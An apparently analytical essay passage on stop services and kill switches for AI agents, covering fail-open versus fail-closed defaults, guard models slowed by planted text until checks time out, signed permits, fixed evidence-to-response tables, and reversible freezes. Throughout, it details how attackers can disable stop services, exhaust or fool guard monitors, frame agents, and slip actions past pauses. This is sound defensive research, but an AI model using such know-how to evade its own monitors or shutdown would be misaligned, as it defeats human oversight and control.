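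The check is in the inference engine because research code, which many teams write and often change, is a poor place for a critical safeguard. Inference engines have fewer and more uniform code paths, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Unlike a pause, the check does not rely on the agent's own harness to carry it out.

But blocking model output doesn't stop everything. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may continue after the job loses its authorisation. A program that the model has already written and started could also keep running.

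If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines deny all the requests it covers until it recovers. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. An intruder who blocks the check can therefore continue at most until a stored permission expires, whereas under soft-fail the intruder could continue indefinitely.

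The same property makes Control Room a target. Someone who wants to halt OpenAI's research can do so by disabling this one service, without forging a stop order for each job. The engines' reaction to tampering may make this even easier, since an attacker might only have to damage the service enough for the engines to stop trusting it. OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, which reduces the risk from accidents more clearly than the risk from sabotage.

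The damage would mostly be idle computers and delayed experiments. Raj notes that OpenAI serves its customers through separate infrastructure with its own means of taking models offline. A bank or hospital that put all its working agents behind a single stop service would have much more to lose.

Control Room's performance is hard to judge. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of it under different operating conditions, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

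### When failing closed is worth the cost

We assumed earlier that a wrongful freeze of the invoice agent costs $2,000 and an undisturbed hijacking costs $198,000. At those costs, failing closed is the cheaper default if the stop service covers only this agent and more than 1 per cent of the service's outages coincide with a hijacking.

A hijacker who expects a freeze has a reason to cause an outage. If hijackers cause 5% of outages, failing open costs an average of about $9,900 per outage, and failing closed costs about $1,900. Failing open would be cheaper if all outages were accidents and an intruder controlled the agent on 1 day in 1,000. Its expected cost would then be $198 per outage, compared with about $2,000 for failing closed.

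The answer changes again when many agents depend on the same service. Suppose there are *N* agents, wrongly freezing each one causes a loss of *C*, and an intruder controls one of them with probability *p* and can cause a loss of *H*. Failing open has an expected loss of *pH*. Failing closed causes a loss of *NC* if there is no intruder and (*N* − 1)*C* if there is one, so its expected loss is *NC* − *pC*. Failing closed therefore has the lower expected loss only when *p* > *NC* / (*C* + *H*).

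With 40 such agents, the threshold is 80,000 / 200,000, or 40 per cent. At 5 per cent, the manufacturer should fail closed for the invoice agent alone but fail open if it has to choose one default for all 40. Several simultaneous hijackings would favour failing closed, as would a much larger *H*, which OpenAI presumably assumes for its most capable models. The calculation gives an ordinary company good reason not to choose one default for all its agents.

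### How long a dangerous agent can keep acting

Even when the stop service works, an agent keeps acting until three delays have passed. Its exposure is

*E* = detection time + decision time + cache or token lifetime.

The worst case uses the longest possible value for each delay. The table assumes that detection takes 12 minutes, as it did at OpenAI in September, and compares Control Room's cache with a token that nobody revokes. The 60-minute token lifetime is also an assumption, since companies can choose different settings.

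| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Cache or token | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35-second cache, software orders the stop | 12 min | Immediate | 35 s | 12 min 35 s |
| 35-second cache, analyst decides | 12 min | 5 min | 35 s | 17 min 35 s |
| 60-minute token left unrevoked, analyst decides | 12 min | 5 min | 60 min | 77 min |
| 35-second cache, decision as slow as in September | 12 min | 152 min | 35 s | 164 min 35 s |

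If the analyst decides quickly, the cache cuts the exposure by almost an hour. But if the decision takes as long as it did in September, the agent runs for more than twice as long as it would with a quick analyst and an unrevoked token. Control Room's 35 seconds start only when the service receives the instruction to stop. Control Room would have shortened the September incident if the monitor had sent that instruction itself, but not if the instruction had still had to wait for someone to decide.

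The delay is the full 60 minutes only if the agent obtained its token just before the administrator cut it off. If the cut-off comes at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average. Revoking the token can remove the delay, but only at enforcement points that check for revocation or are notified of it. Many gateways check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

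Detection time is the least certain of the three because it has no upper limit. If the monitor misses the intrusion, the process never starts, so a company can guarantee a maximum time only for the part after an alarm.

A cap on transfers can also limit the damage. A hijacker who sends $3,000 a minute can take about $53,000 in 17 minutes 35 seconds and $231,000 in 77 minutes. If the bank allows at most $30,000 in any 60 minutes, the loss over 77 minutes cannot exceed $60,000. The cap works even if every stop order fails, but it also slows the agent down at the end of a busy quarter.

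### Guard models that run out of time

A guard model that reviews each action raises the same question about defaults, because the agent has to wait for its verdict. *From Shield to Target*, the June 2026 study of attacks that make guards reason at great length, measured how long that wait can become. The attacker only has to place text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file.

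The researchers developed their texts on one small open model and then tried them on eight others. The guards produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as usual. Six earlier methods of exhausting language models increased output to at most 1.2 times the usual amount. Some of the guards were old models, but the more recent Gemini 3 Flash still produced about 18 to 24 times its usual output.

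The largest slowdown came in a test with several cooperating agents, where one check took 731 seconds, 148 times as long as normal. On average, checks took 10 times as long when the text arrived in a tool's output, 8 times as long when it arrived in a message between agents, and 1.6 times as long when it was in the user's instruction. The invoice agent is exposed to the larger slowdowns because most of what it reads comes from outside the company.

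The delay also spread to agents that had read nothing harmful. When four agents shared one guard, a single affected agent occupied it for more than 12 minutes. Overall throughput fell by 23 per cent, and the other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds. An attacker can therefore slow down an agent he cannot reach if it shares a guard with one he can.

The researchers tested time limits by giving a web agent ten tasks in a test shop. It completed five without an attack. When the system allowed actions after a 30-second timeout, the agent completed six tasks under attack, but ten of the 11 steps in the checkout task went ahead on a timeout and the agent submitted a payment without any review. When the system instead blocked actions after 30 seconds, it blocked 34 of 55 and the agent completed three tasks.

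Ten tasks are too few to show a real difference between three, five and six completions. The unreviewed payment and the 34 blocked actions are better evidence that the same text can suppress a check under one setting and stop legitimate work under the other.

None of the three countermeasures the researchers considered solved the problem. A commercial-style filter for prompt injections rated the texts as almost certainly harmless. Limiting the guard's output still left open what to do when the guard stops without a verdict. The researchers also argue that more capable guards are more vulnerable because they follow the texts' misleading structure more closely, but their results on this are mixed. When they tried one text on three models in the web test, GPT-4o mini slowed down 28-fold and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner, only 7-fold.

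The manufacturer could reduce the damage by giving the guard a separate time allowance for each agent, so that one slow check does not hold up the others. It could also treat an unusually slow check as a warning about the document the agent has just read. If the gateway then set that invoice aside and let the agent continue with the next, the attacker would mostly delay his own invoice. The study did not test either measure. The second would also require the system to remove the invoice's text from the agent's working memory, because the text could otherwise slow every later check.

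### Making a stop service harder to disable

Running several copies of the stop service is the obvious protection against outages. If each copy is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time and failures are independent, three copies will all be down at once only one billionth of the time. In practice, the copies often share software, settings and administrator accounts, so an attacker who can disable one can probably disable the rest. Placing them in different buildings helps against a power cut but not a stolen administrator password.

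The company also has to decide how many copies must answer. If permission from any one copy is enough, an intruder who controls one can keep an agent running despite a freeze. But if any one copy can block an agent without proof, the intruder can freeze every agent.

Signed freeze orders and four copies of the stop service prevent a dishonest copy from hiding a freeze, as long as at most one copy is dishonest. The security tool treats a freeze as recorded once three copies have confirmed it, and the gateway asks three copies before it lets an agent act. Any two groups of three copies share at least two, and at least one of those is honest and will send the gateway the signed order. A dishonest copy cannot forge an order because it lacks the signing key, and it cannot revive an old freeze because the gateway checks for outdated orders. Both recording and checking a freeze still work if one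 copy does not answer.

But every action now needs three answers. Short-lived signed permits avoid most of that traffic. The stop service issues the agent a permit that lasts a few minutes, and enforcement points check its signature and expiry time without contacting the service. To freeze the agent, the service stops renewing the permit. An attacker who blocks the service's messages can then keep the agent running only until its last permit expires, whereas blocking a conventional stop order could keep it running indefinitely.

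Let *L* be the lifetime of a permit and *R* the time between renewals. After a freeze, an agent can keep working for at most *L*, and legitimate agents can work through any outage shorter than *L* − *R*. With a ten-minute permit renewed every two minutes, a freeze can take up to ten minutes to stop an agent, and an outage of less than eight minutes doesn't interrupt legitimate agents. A 35-second permit renewed every ten seconds makes the freeze much faster, but it also lets an attacker stop all the agents with an outage of about 35 seconds.

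The manufacturer can also send each gateway an immediate stop order. The order normally takes effect within seconds, and if someone blocks it, the permit still expires. The gateways need accurate clocks that an agent cannot change, because a slow clock extends every permit.

The most useful measure is probably to choose a different default for each type of action. For the invoice agent, the gateway could apply the following rules when it cannot reach the stop service:

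| Action | What the gateway does during an outage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read and sort invoices | Allows it for up to four hours | A hijacker can keep reading confidential mail |
| Prepare payments without sending them | Allows it and marks them for review | Staff may approve a bad payment in a hurry |
| Pay a known supplier a normal amount | Allows it for ten minutes, then holds the payment | A few wrong payments may go out |
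| Pay a new account or change a supplier's bank details | Refuses at once | A genuine new supplier has to wait |

Under these rules, a hijacker cannot use an outage to send money to a new account, and a saboteur has to keep the outage going for more than ten minutes to delay any routine payment. In the shop experiment, a similar rule would have held the unreviewed payment while letting the agent keep searching and comparing products. That experiment applied one default to every action, so it does not show how well a mix of defaults would work.

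The gateway must classify each action from the request and from records such as the list of known suppliers. If it relied on the agent's description, a hijacked agent could label any payment as routine. Someone who can add a supplier to the list before the outage can also get around the rule, so adding a supplier needs at least as much protection as paying one.

Restoring the stop service after an outage also has risks. In one incident OpenAI describes, a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models, but other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes took effect at once and removed several inference engines from service, which disrupted models for about 30 minutes.

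A stop service that has been offline can have a similar queue of old orders. Before it lets agents resume, it should discard orders that newer ones have replaced, apply any freezes that are still valid, and then renew permits in small groups. If it renewed the permits first, an agent that an analyst had tried to freeze during the outage would get another ten minutes to run.

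## Fixed rules from evidence to response

A working stop service carries out mistaken orders as reliably as justified ones, so the choice of order needs its own protection. A language model is poorly suited to making that choice, because a sentence in an invoice it reads can change its answer. Under deterministic mapping, a model may help classify the evidence, but a fixed, versioned table determines the response that software may carry out.

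### A table for the invoice agent

The table works as a function:

*response* = *f*(evidence class, corroboration, criticality, state)

A published table sets the response to evidence against an agent, based on four inputs. The evidence class is the kind of evidence, such as a failed attestation or an unusual call rate. Corroboration is the independent support for that evidence. Criticality reflects how much harm the agent could do and how much harm stopping it would cause. State covers current circumstances, such as an approved software update. The same inputs always give the same response until someone publishes a new version of the table.

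The manufacturer could use the following rules for its invoice agent. Criticality is high in every row because the agent moves money, so the table leaves it out.

| Evidence class | Corroboration | State | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email or ticket claims that the agent is compromised | None | Any | Open a case for an analyst; no restriction |
| Unusual call rate | None | Ordinary day | Throttle the agent and hold payments to new accounts |
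| Unusual call rate | None | Quarter-end | Hold payments to new accounts |
| Unusual call rate | The bank's log shows refused payments | Any | Freeze |
| The gateway records an attempt to pay an account that is not on the supplier list | None | Any | Refuse that payment and set the invoice aside |
| The gateway records several such attempts | They follow invoices from three unrelated suppliers | Any | Freeze |
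| Attestation shows unapproved software | None needed | No approved update under way | Freeze |
| Someone submits what appears to be the agent's bank key | The bank confirms that the key is genuine | Any | Revoke that key and issue a new one |

If several rows match, the strictest response applies. These rules would still have frozen the agent in the quarter-end false alarm described earlier.

Fixed rules are easier to inspect, reproduce and test at boundary values than a model's decisions, as *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) points out. In *SOCpilot* (2026), models from two providers received the same instructions and incidents, but their response plans broke the written policy at different rates. The response agents that Barnes tested often stopped the wrong targets, which is another reason not to let a model choose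 the response.

The classification remains a weak point, because a model that can label any text as a failed attestation still controls the response. The manufacturer should have ordinary code classify each piece of evidence by its source, so that only the component that checks attestations can report a failed one. The model could then help to sort ambiguous behaviour, for which the table allows milder responses.

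*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) restricts the model in a similar way. The model supplies a type of action, such as blocking a network address, and the address to block. Other software checks the format of the address and builds the command. This makes it very hard for an attacker to insert their own command, but a correctly formatted address can still belong to an innocent supplier.

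In *CyberLLM* (2026), a defence for vehicles, a fixed playbook picks the core steps and a model may only propose additions. A separate model checks whether each action serves its purpose, and an action goes ahead only if both this model and the fixed rules approve it. This is a good safeguard against false containment, but an attacker who misleads the checking model can block a justified freeze.

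### Why one alarm is weak evidence

Suppose a company hosts agents for many manufacturers and runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, and intruders control 5 of them. Its detector catches 95 per cent of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of legitimate ones. It therefore raises about 5 true alarms a day (0.95 × 5 = 4.75) and about 50 false ones (0.005 × 9,995). Only 9 per cent of the alarms are correct, even though the detector classifies 99.5 per cent of all sessions correctly.

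Suppose the company also requires a second signal, which catches 80 per cent of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of legitimate ones. If its errors are independent of the detector's, 3.8 true alarms and 1 false one remain, so 79 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct.

| What triggers a response | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | 4.75 | 50 | 9% |
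| Both signals, with independent errors | 3.8 | 1 | 79% |
| Both signals, where the second also fires in 60% of the detector's false alarms | 3.8 | 30 | 11% |
| Both signals, while an attacker forges only the first in 39 more sessions | 3.8 | 1.8 | 68% |
| Both signals, while an attacker forges both in 39 more sessions | 3.8 | 40 | 9% |

Corroboration also makes the company miss about one more hijacking a day. If each session has the costs assumed for the invoice agent ($2,000 for a wrongful freeze and $198,000 for an undisturbed hijacking), freezing on the detector alone costs about $100,000 a day in wrongful freezes. Requiring both signals reduces this to $2,000 but adds about $188,000 in losses from hijackings, so it is the worse rule at these costs.

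A graduated response is better than either. Suppose a hold on payments to new accounts costs $100 when it is a mistake and prevents 90 per cent of a hijacker's takings. If the company imposes the hold when the detector raises an alarm and freezes the agent only when both signals agree, the daily cost falls to about $26,000. For the same reason, the invoice agent's table specifies a hold for a lone anomaly.

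### One attacker writing to both channels

The benefit of a second signal depends on who can write to it. An attacker who can forge only the first signal does limited damage, as the fourth row of the base-rate table shows. An attacker who can forge both needs to do so in only about 1 in 250 legitimate sessions to bring the share of correct alarms back down to 9 per cent. The company is then worse off than with the detector alone, because its alarms are no more reliable and it misses more hijackings. An attacker who wants to stop one particular agent needs to forge both signals only once.

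The number of products that raise an alarm is a poor measure of corroboration. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that a monitor designed to be separate from the agent may still share infrastructure, administrators or data sources with it, and that a compromise of any of these can compromise both.

The gateway's and the bank's logs can mislead a detector together, even though different organisations keep them. A single rigged invoice could trick the agent into making many calls and requesting payments that the bank refuses. Both logs would be accurate, but the activity they recorded would have one cause. Counting only refusals that involve several unrelated suppliers would reduce this risk, but it would delay the freeze if a real hijacker used a single invoice. During that delay, the hold on new accounts has to limit the damage.

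### Integrity failures and ambiguous behaviour

Shajari's framework, called ACCA, ties an agent's permissions to current evidence that it can use them safely. Permissions shrink when the evidence weakens and can grow again, up to a ceiling that the agent's owner sets. Shajari anticipates an "authority-denial attack", in which an adversary produces seemingly damaging evidence so that the agent keeps losing permissions. Each loss also invalidates the agent's already approved actions, because their version number (the "authority epoch") is then out of date.

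The paper argues that the possibility of such an attack does not justify ignoring damaging evidence. It recommends that policies distinguish well-supported, critical integrity failures, such as a failed cryptographic check, from ambiguous behaviour. A critical failure may justify an immediate restriction. For ambiguous behaviour, a policy should specify what corroboration is needed, the scope of the response and the threshold for a stronger one. An agent may change its mind or explore an unusual idea for good reasons, so a single anomaly does not prove it has failed.

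The distinction is useful because an outsider can easily make an agent behave oddly but can rarely forge a failed attestation. But anyone who can block the network connection can cause a missing attestation, so the manufacturer should treat one as an outage and not as proof of tampering.

A legitimate update can also make an attestation fail, so the table makes an exception for approved updates. The exception should cover only the exact version the company approved. Otherwise, an intruder could wait for an update and install his own software.

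Shajari also recommends hysteresis, setting different thresholds for restricting and restoring permissions, so that an agent near a threshold does not repeatedly lose and regain them. Shajari adds that hysteresis must never delay the response to a confirmed integrity failure. But hysteresis also benefits someone who frames an agent, because a higher threshold for restoring permissions prolongs the restriction.

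Many responses in the framework let the agent keep working. In one example, outside text appears to be influencing a trading agent against its instructions. The agent may keep analysing the market and proposing orders of up to $1,000, but a person has to approve them. Someone who framed the agent would therefore slow it down without stopping its research.

The evidence for the framework is limited. Shajari tested it in simulated trading scenarios from the same project and assumed that nobody could tamper with the evidence the framework uses. Shajari acknowledges that the proposed defences against authority denial are untested.

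### The AEGIS ladder for supercomputers

AEGIS, a more complete system, ties each verdict to a response. Li, Niu and colleagues built it to contain hijacked agents on supercomputers that many researchers share (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). Each agent has a profile of the files, network addresses, tools, running time and data volumes it may use. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and normally reports every second to a central verifier, which compares the report with the profile.

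| Verdict | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor violation | Throttle the agent's processor and memory use |
| Moderate violation | Withdraw its access to shared files |
| Severe violation | Suspend its job |
| Critical violation | End its job and revoke its credentials |

AEGIS detected all four staged attacks in each of three trials, typically within about half a second. It raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions across six workflows, but Li and colleagues caution that false alarms are still possible. If the actions were independent, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent per action, which would be far too high for an agent that takes 50 steps a day.

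The experiments did not test whether an attacker could create a violation to stop a legitimate agent. This is probably harder than planting a false log entry, because the verifier relies mainly on what the agent actually did. But an attacker might be able to abuse the rule for catching agents that secretly pass data to each other. The verifier raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, so someone with an agent on the same supercomputer could trigger an alert by writing to a location that the victim routinely reads. Whether this led to containment would depend on the sharing that the victim's profile allows.

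Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system can only be as good as its profiles, because it does not count an action as a violation if a profile wrongly permits it. Ending a job, the top step of the ladder, also calls for caution because it can destroy the evidence that would expose a false accusation.

### Limits on when and where software may act

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes that companies specify the assets, times, data and responses for which defensive software may act alone. The idea is adapted from self-driving cars, whose manufacturers specify the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. In its example, the software may isolate a test machine alone but needs two approvals to isolate a customer-facing service. It may never revoke credentials across a whole company. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the software may only recommend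 a response.

In one scenario from Kang and colleagues, defensive software detects mass renaming of files on an important server, which is typical of ransomware. The software isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes a service account. The renaming turns out to be an approved data migration, and customers lose a service. Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and would suspend the software's authority after repeated false alarms about the same class of critical asset.

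This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how many false alarms the remedy would prevent. The choice of signs also matters. File renaming and heavy disk activity would be poor corroboration for each other, because a migration causes both. A migration wouldn't produce a ransom demand, although an attacker trying to frame the server could plant one.

An attacker could use the other safeguards to suppress containment. He could block the feed of planned changes so that the software could only give advice. Or he could stage false alarms about payment agents until the manufacturer suspended automatic containment for all of them. The manufacturer could avoid this by falling back to a narrow response, such as the hold on new accounts, instead of none.

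In a second scenario, a server's clock drifts after maintenance and valid one-time passwords stop working. The automated defence misclassifies the failures as an attack and revokes credentials across the company. Kang and colleagues would remove that power from the software and have it use narrower measures, such as limiting login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity. Most people could then keep working, whatever caused the false alarm.

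### Protected assets

A company may forbid software from ever disrupting its most important systems. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Addington, describes Agent-Lock, which treats a language model's proposals as untrusted. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and versioned rules allow it, block it or pass it to a person. The rules block every disruptive action against "Tier-0" assets, such as the servers that verify logins.

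Addington tested the system on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times with an agent based on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

| Result | Agent without the rules | Agent with Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats handled correctly | 98% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive actions after harmless anomalies | 14% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive actions after planted instructions or forged logs | 22% | 0% |

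None of ten planted instructions succeeded when there was a check on whether the evidence came from a trustworthy source. Eight succeeded without the check, even though the resulting actions were in the correct format. However, only five of the 50 incidents contained forged logs that implicated the company's own machines, and the results combine these with the planted instructions, so they are weak evidence about framing.

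The paper also includes a proof that a forged log record cannot lead the system to disrupt a protected asset. The proof assumes that the inventory of protected assets is correct, that allowed actions have no hidden side effects and that the attacker forges at most one record per decision. The last assumption matters little for protected assets, because the rule blocks the action whatever the logs contain. It matters much more for other assets, where the decision depends on trusted evidence and an attacker might forge two records.

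Absolute protection also helps intruders, because the software cannot isolate a protected login server even after an intruder takes it over. Agent-Lock treats any machine missing from the inventory as Tier-0, so an intruder who connects his own machine might get the same protection. For AI agents, the manufacturer can reverse this default and give unregistered agents no credentials.

Protecting a function may be safer than protecting a particular account. Agent-Lock has a rule against any series of actions that would cut off monitoring or login services. A similar rule in Enriquez's 18-account test could have let Defender disable individual administrators as long as one working account remained. An intruder might control that last account, so the company would need to reserve it for emergencies and store its password offline.

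### Caps that shelter real attackers

A cap on automatic freezes limits the damage when all other checks fail. If the manufacturer has 40 agents like the invoice agent, an attacker who froze them all would cost it $80,000. With a cap of three freezes an hour, the attacker could cause only $6,000 of damage in the first hour, which gives staff time to notice.

But an attacker can use up the cap by provoking three false freezes, then use an agent he has hijacked for the rest of the hour. At $3,000 a minute, he could take up to $180,000. A strict cap also makes freezing too slow to stop a large attack. At three freezes an hour, freezing the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have taken almost ten days.

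Reaching the cap should therefore change the response rather than stop it. After the manufacturer's third freeze, software could hold payments to new accounts by any further suspect agents and call an analyst. Failed attestations should not count towards the cap, because outsiders can rarely forge them. Agent-Lock similarly passes the decision to a person after more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. Addington did not test this rule, and an attacker could still use it to overwhelm the analyst.

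If the hosting company exceeds a cap of three freezes an hour, it almost certainly faces a large attack, a campaign of false accusations or a fault, all of which need a person's attention. Its two-signal rule would produce about 4.8 freezes a day, or 0.2 an hour. If these came at random, more than three would occur in an hour only about once every two years.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation* limits the number of actions in each cycle and adds a cool-down period before the same rule can act on the same target again. This stops one noisy alarm from triggering repeated actions. But an attacker can provoke a false alarm, wait for the analyst to release the agent, and then hijack it before the cool-down ends. The manufacturer could end the cool-down early if evidence arrives from a different channel.

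Automatic adjustments to trust have a similar weakness. Agent-Lock gives each source of evidence a trust score *τ* between 0 and 1. After each incident, the new score is (1 − *η*)*τ* + *η* if the evidence proved sound and (1 − *η*)*τ* if it did not, where *η* sets how quickly the score changes. Suppose *η* is 0.2, a source starts at 0.9, and the system needs a score of at least 0.7 to act. One false alarm lowers the score to 0.72, and a second lowers it to 0.58. By staging two false alarms, an attacker could make the system ignore the source's warning of a real attack, at least until sound evidence had raised the score again.

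### Predictable rules and new attacks

An attacker who knows the rules knows how much he can do without triggering a freeze, and which evidence to forge if he wants to trigger one. Keeping the exact thresholds confidential makes this a little harder, but he can learn a lot by setting off harmless alarms and watching the response. Rules that rely on records he cannot write to are more robust, because knowing the rules does not help him forge the evidence. Fixed rules also help the defender, who can calculate in advance how much damage each kind of forged evidence could cause.

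Experimental evidence supports the objection that fixed rules miss new attacks. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines fixed rules with a language model, and tests it against seven kinds of attack on two live test networks. The rules respond quickly to known threats and keep working if the model is unavailable. The model then uses a memory of earlier alarms and responses to look for threats the rules missed.

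In one attack, the signs of intrusion were too noisy for a fixed threshold. The rules alone lost all five defended targets, while the combined system kept all five. In another, an intruder kept returning with a stolen credential. The rules ended each session but did nothing about the credential, which the combined system eventually restricted. Adding the model did not weaken containment of any attack that the rules could already handle.

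A better table could deal with the returning intruder by including recent responses in the agent's state and allowing a stronger response when a milder one has failed. The noisy attack is a more serious problem, since nobody can write a rule for a pattern they have not anticipated. Boboila and colleagues showed that a model can find attacks that rules miss. However, they excluded attacks on the defence itself and intruders who adapt to its responses, so their results do not show how easily an attacker could use that model to stop a legitimate system.

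The manufacturer can use the model by adding a row for it to the table. If the model flags a possible attack that no rule describes, software may hold payments to new accounts and call an analyst, but it may not freeze the agent. Someone who manipulated the model into a false alarm could then delay a new supplier's first payment but could not stop other payments. However, a hijacker with a new technique could keep paying known suppliers until the analyst arrived.

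The table also needs regular updates. Addington recommends that staff review each change and replay old incidents against it before it takes effect, and that emergency rules expire automatically. *AIR* (2026) provides a language for rules that specify what triggers a check, how to identify an incident, and how to contain it and recover. After an incident, the system also derives new rules to prevent similar incidents.

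A system that learns rules from incidents is vulnerable to the kind of "allergy" attack made on worm filters, in which attackers chose what the filters learned to block. Someone could stage an incident with invoices that resemble a real supplier's, and the system might learn to block that supplier. Replaying old incidents might not reveal the mistake, particularly if the supplier were new. A person should therefore approve each learned rule after checking which legitimate work it would stop.

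## Freezes that can be undone

Any rule for automatic freezes will sometimes stop the wrong agent, and the harm depends on how quickly and completely someone can undo the freeze. Undoing it takes more than switching the agent back on, because some payments may be only partly processed, other agents may have stopped too, and the person asking for the release may be the attacker.

### From running to released or revoked

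A reversible freeze takes an agent through a few states. A running agent becomes frozen, and an analyst then puts it under review. The review ends in either release or revocation. For each transition, the company has to decide who may cause it, what it preserves and what happens to actions in flight, meaning those the agent has started but not finished. The manufacturer could use these rules for its invoice agent:

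| Transition | Who may cause it | What stays intact | Actions in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running to frozen | Software following a response rule, or an analyst | Memory, task queue and logs; credentials still exist, but enforcement points refuse them | The gateway refuses unsent payments and lists those already at the bank |
| Frozen to under review | An analyst | The same, plus a read-only copy as evidence | The analyst asks the bank what became of each listed payment |
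| Under review to released | An authorised reviewer | Memory and queue, without any suspect documents; credentials work again | Unsent payments need new approval |
| Under review to revoked | An authorised reviewer | The evidence, and a list of unfinished work | Staff take over legitimate payments and try to recall the others |
| Frozen to released without review | Expiry of a freeze lease | Everything the freeze preserved | Unsent payments need new approval |

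If the company disables credentials instead of revoking them, it doesn't have to issue new ones after a false alarm. But if an intruder has copied the bank key, the bank has to suspend the key too. If the bank can only cancel keys, that part of the freeze is permanent.

If a rigged invoice misled the agent, its text is probably still in the agent's preserved memory, and the agent may misbehave again as soon as it resumes. The analyst could instead restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, from before the agent read the invoice. But the agent would then repeat whatever it did afterwards. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that resuming from an earlier checkpoint in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, runs all the later steps again, including calls to tools, so the invoice agent might pay the same suppliers twice.

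*Safe to Resume?* also distinguishes between checkpoints of the framework's state, the agent's workspace, and the whole operating system or virtual machine. An analyst looking for an intruder probably needs the last kind, because a framework checkpoint may not show a program that the agent started in the background.

### Actions that slip past a pause

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether agents stop when six open-source frameworks pause or cancel them. Five of the frameworks can wait for a person's approval before a sensitive action. In all five, if the agent had started a second action in the same step, that action went ahead during the pause, and a later rejection could not undo it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions in later steps did.

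Actions also slipped through in 215 of 1,200 runs with real language models. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the gap did not matter. But Khan found that planted text could make an agent combine actions in the way that opens the gap. An attacker who expects a pause could use such text to get a harmful action through.

Cancellation was also unreliable. In every framework, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. Khan proposes SoundGate, a gate outside the framework that holds or refuses each action. It blocked all the violations found in the tests, provided every action went through it. This supports enforcing a freeze at the manufacturer's gateway instead of relying on the harness to pause.

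Even the gateway cannot recall a payment it has already sent. If the freeze arrives before the bank confirms the payment, the company does not know whether the supplier has the money. The gateway should mark the payment as unknown and check with the bank before anyone releases the agent. It should also give each payment a unique number so the bank can recognise and refuse a repeat.

### Approvals from before the freeze

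A payment approved at 10:00 may still be queued when a freeze begins at 10:05. The ACCA framework handles this with an authority epoch, the version number of an agent's permissions. The number goes up whenever the permissions change, whether they shrink or grow, and each approved action carries the number in force when it was approved.

Shajari illustrates this with a trading agent whose order is approved under epoch 41 and queued. Before another program submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. A program that treated the queued order as already approved would still send it. An enforcement point that compares epochs rejects the order, which then needs full authorisation under epoch 42. A system that reacted only to policy edits or withdrawn credentials could miss the problem, because neither occurs in this example.

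In Shajari's test of the mechanism, a local gateway received an order approved under epoch 1 after the epoch had changed to 2, and rejected it before it reached a simulated broker. In a separate test, the agent regained its permissions under epoch 3 when market conditions returned to normal.

A release should likewise start a new epoch. If it restored the old one, all the approvals from before the freeze would become valid again, including any that a hijacker had obtained. But an innocent agent then has to get its pending actions approved again. The prototype has only one epoch for all of an agent's permissions, so even a small change to one permission means that all the agent's pending actions need new approval.

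Advancing an epoch stops only the actions that are checked against it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested what happens when someone tries to stop an action that a program has already scheduled. The action still took effect in both runs that only cancelled the task, and in the one run that only advanced the epoch. Adding a "fence", a check at the point where the action takes effect, blocked it in both runs. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program with out-of-date information. These were a handful of local runs with no outside services, but they show clearly that the fence stopped the action.

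Because the manufacturer does not control the bank, it makes its last check just before sending a payment. A freeze that arrives a moment later will not stop that payment unless the bank also compares epochs. Zhu and Wang's system reports "indeterminate" when it lacks proof that an outside service has stopped, and never treats a timeout as success. An analyst's screen should likewise distinguish "frozen" from "probably frozen", because they call for different next steps.

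### Doing the same work twice

A resumed agent can also repeat work it has already done. In Khan's tests, the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated an action that came before the approval request in the same step, while three other frameworks did not.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) examined this in more detail in five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. According to the documentation for one, CrewAI, restoring a checkpoint will not rerun completed work, but the version tested did rerun completed steps that had outside effects. The manufacturer therefore has to test how its framework resumes, and test again if it upgrades or switches frameworks.

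A single approval could also trigger the same action several times. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, each ran the approved action once in 36 of 40 test configurations. Khan fixed this by having each process try to claim the approval in shared storage before acting, so that only the first could continue. A release order for a frozen agent needs the same protection, because two servers that receive it might otherwise each start a copy of the agent.

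### Agents that depend on the frozen agent

Agents often give other agents work and some of their own authority, so freezing one agent can stop others that are not suspected of anything. *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026) proposes rules for such cases. It is part of AIAM-1, a specification that AEGIS Operations LLC is writing, which is a different project from the AEGIS system for supercomputers. The document is a version 0.1 draft and not an accepted standard.

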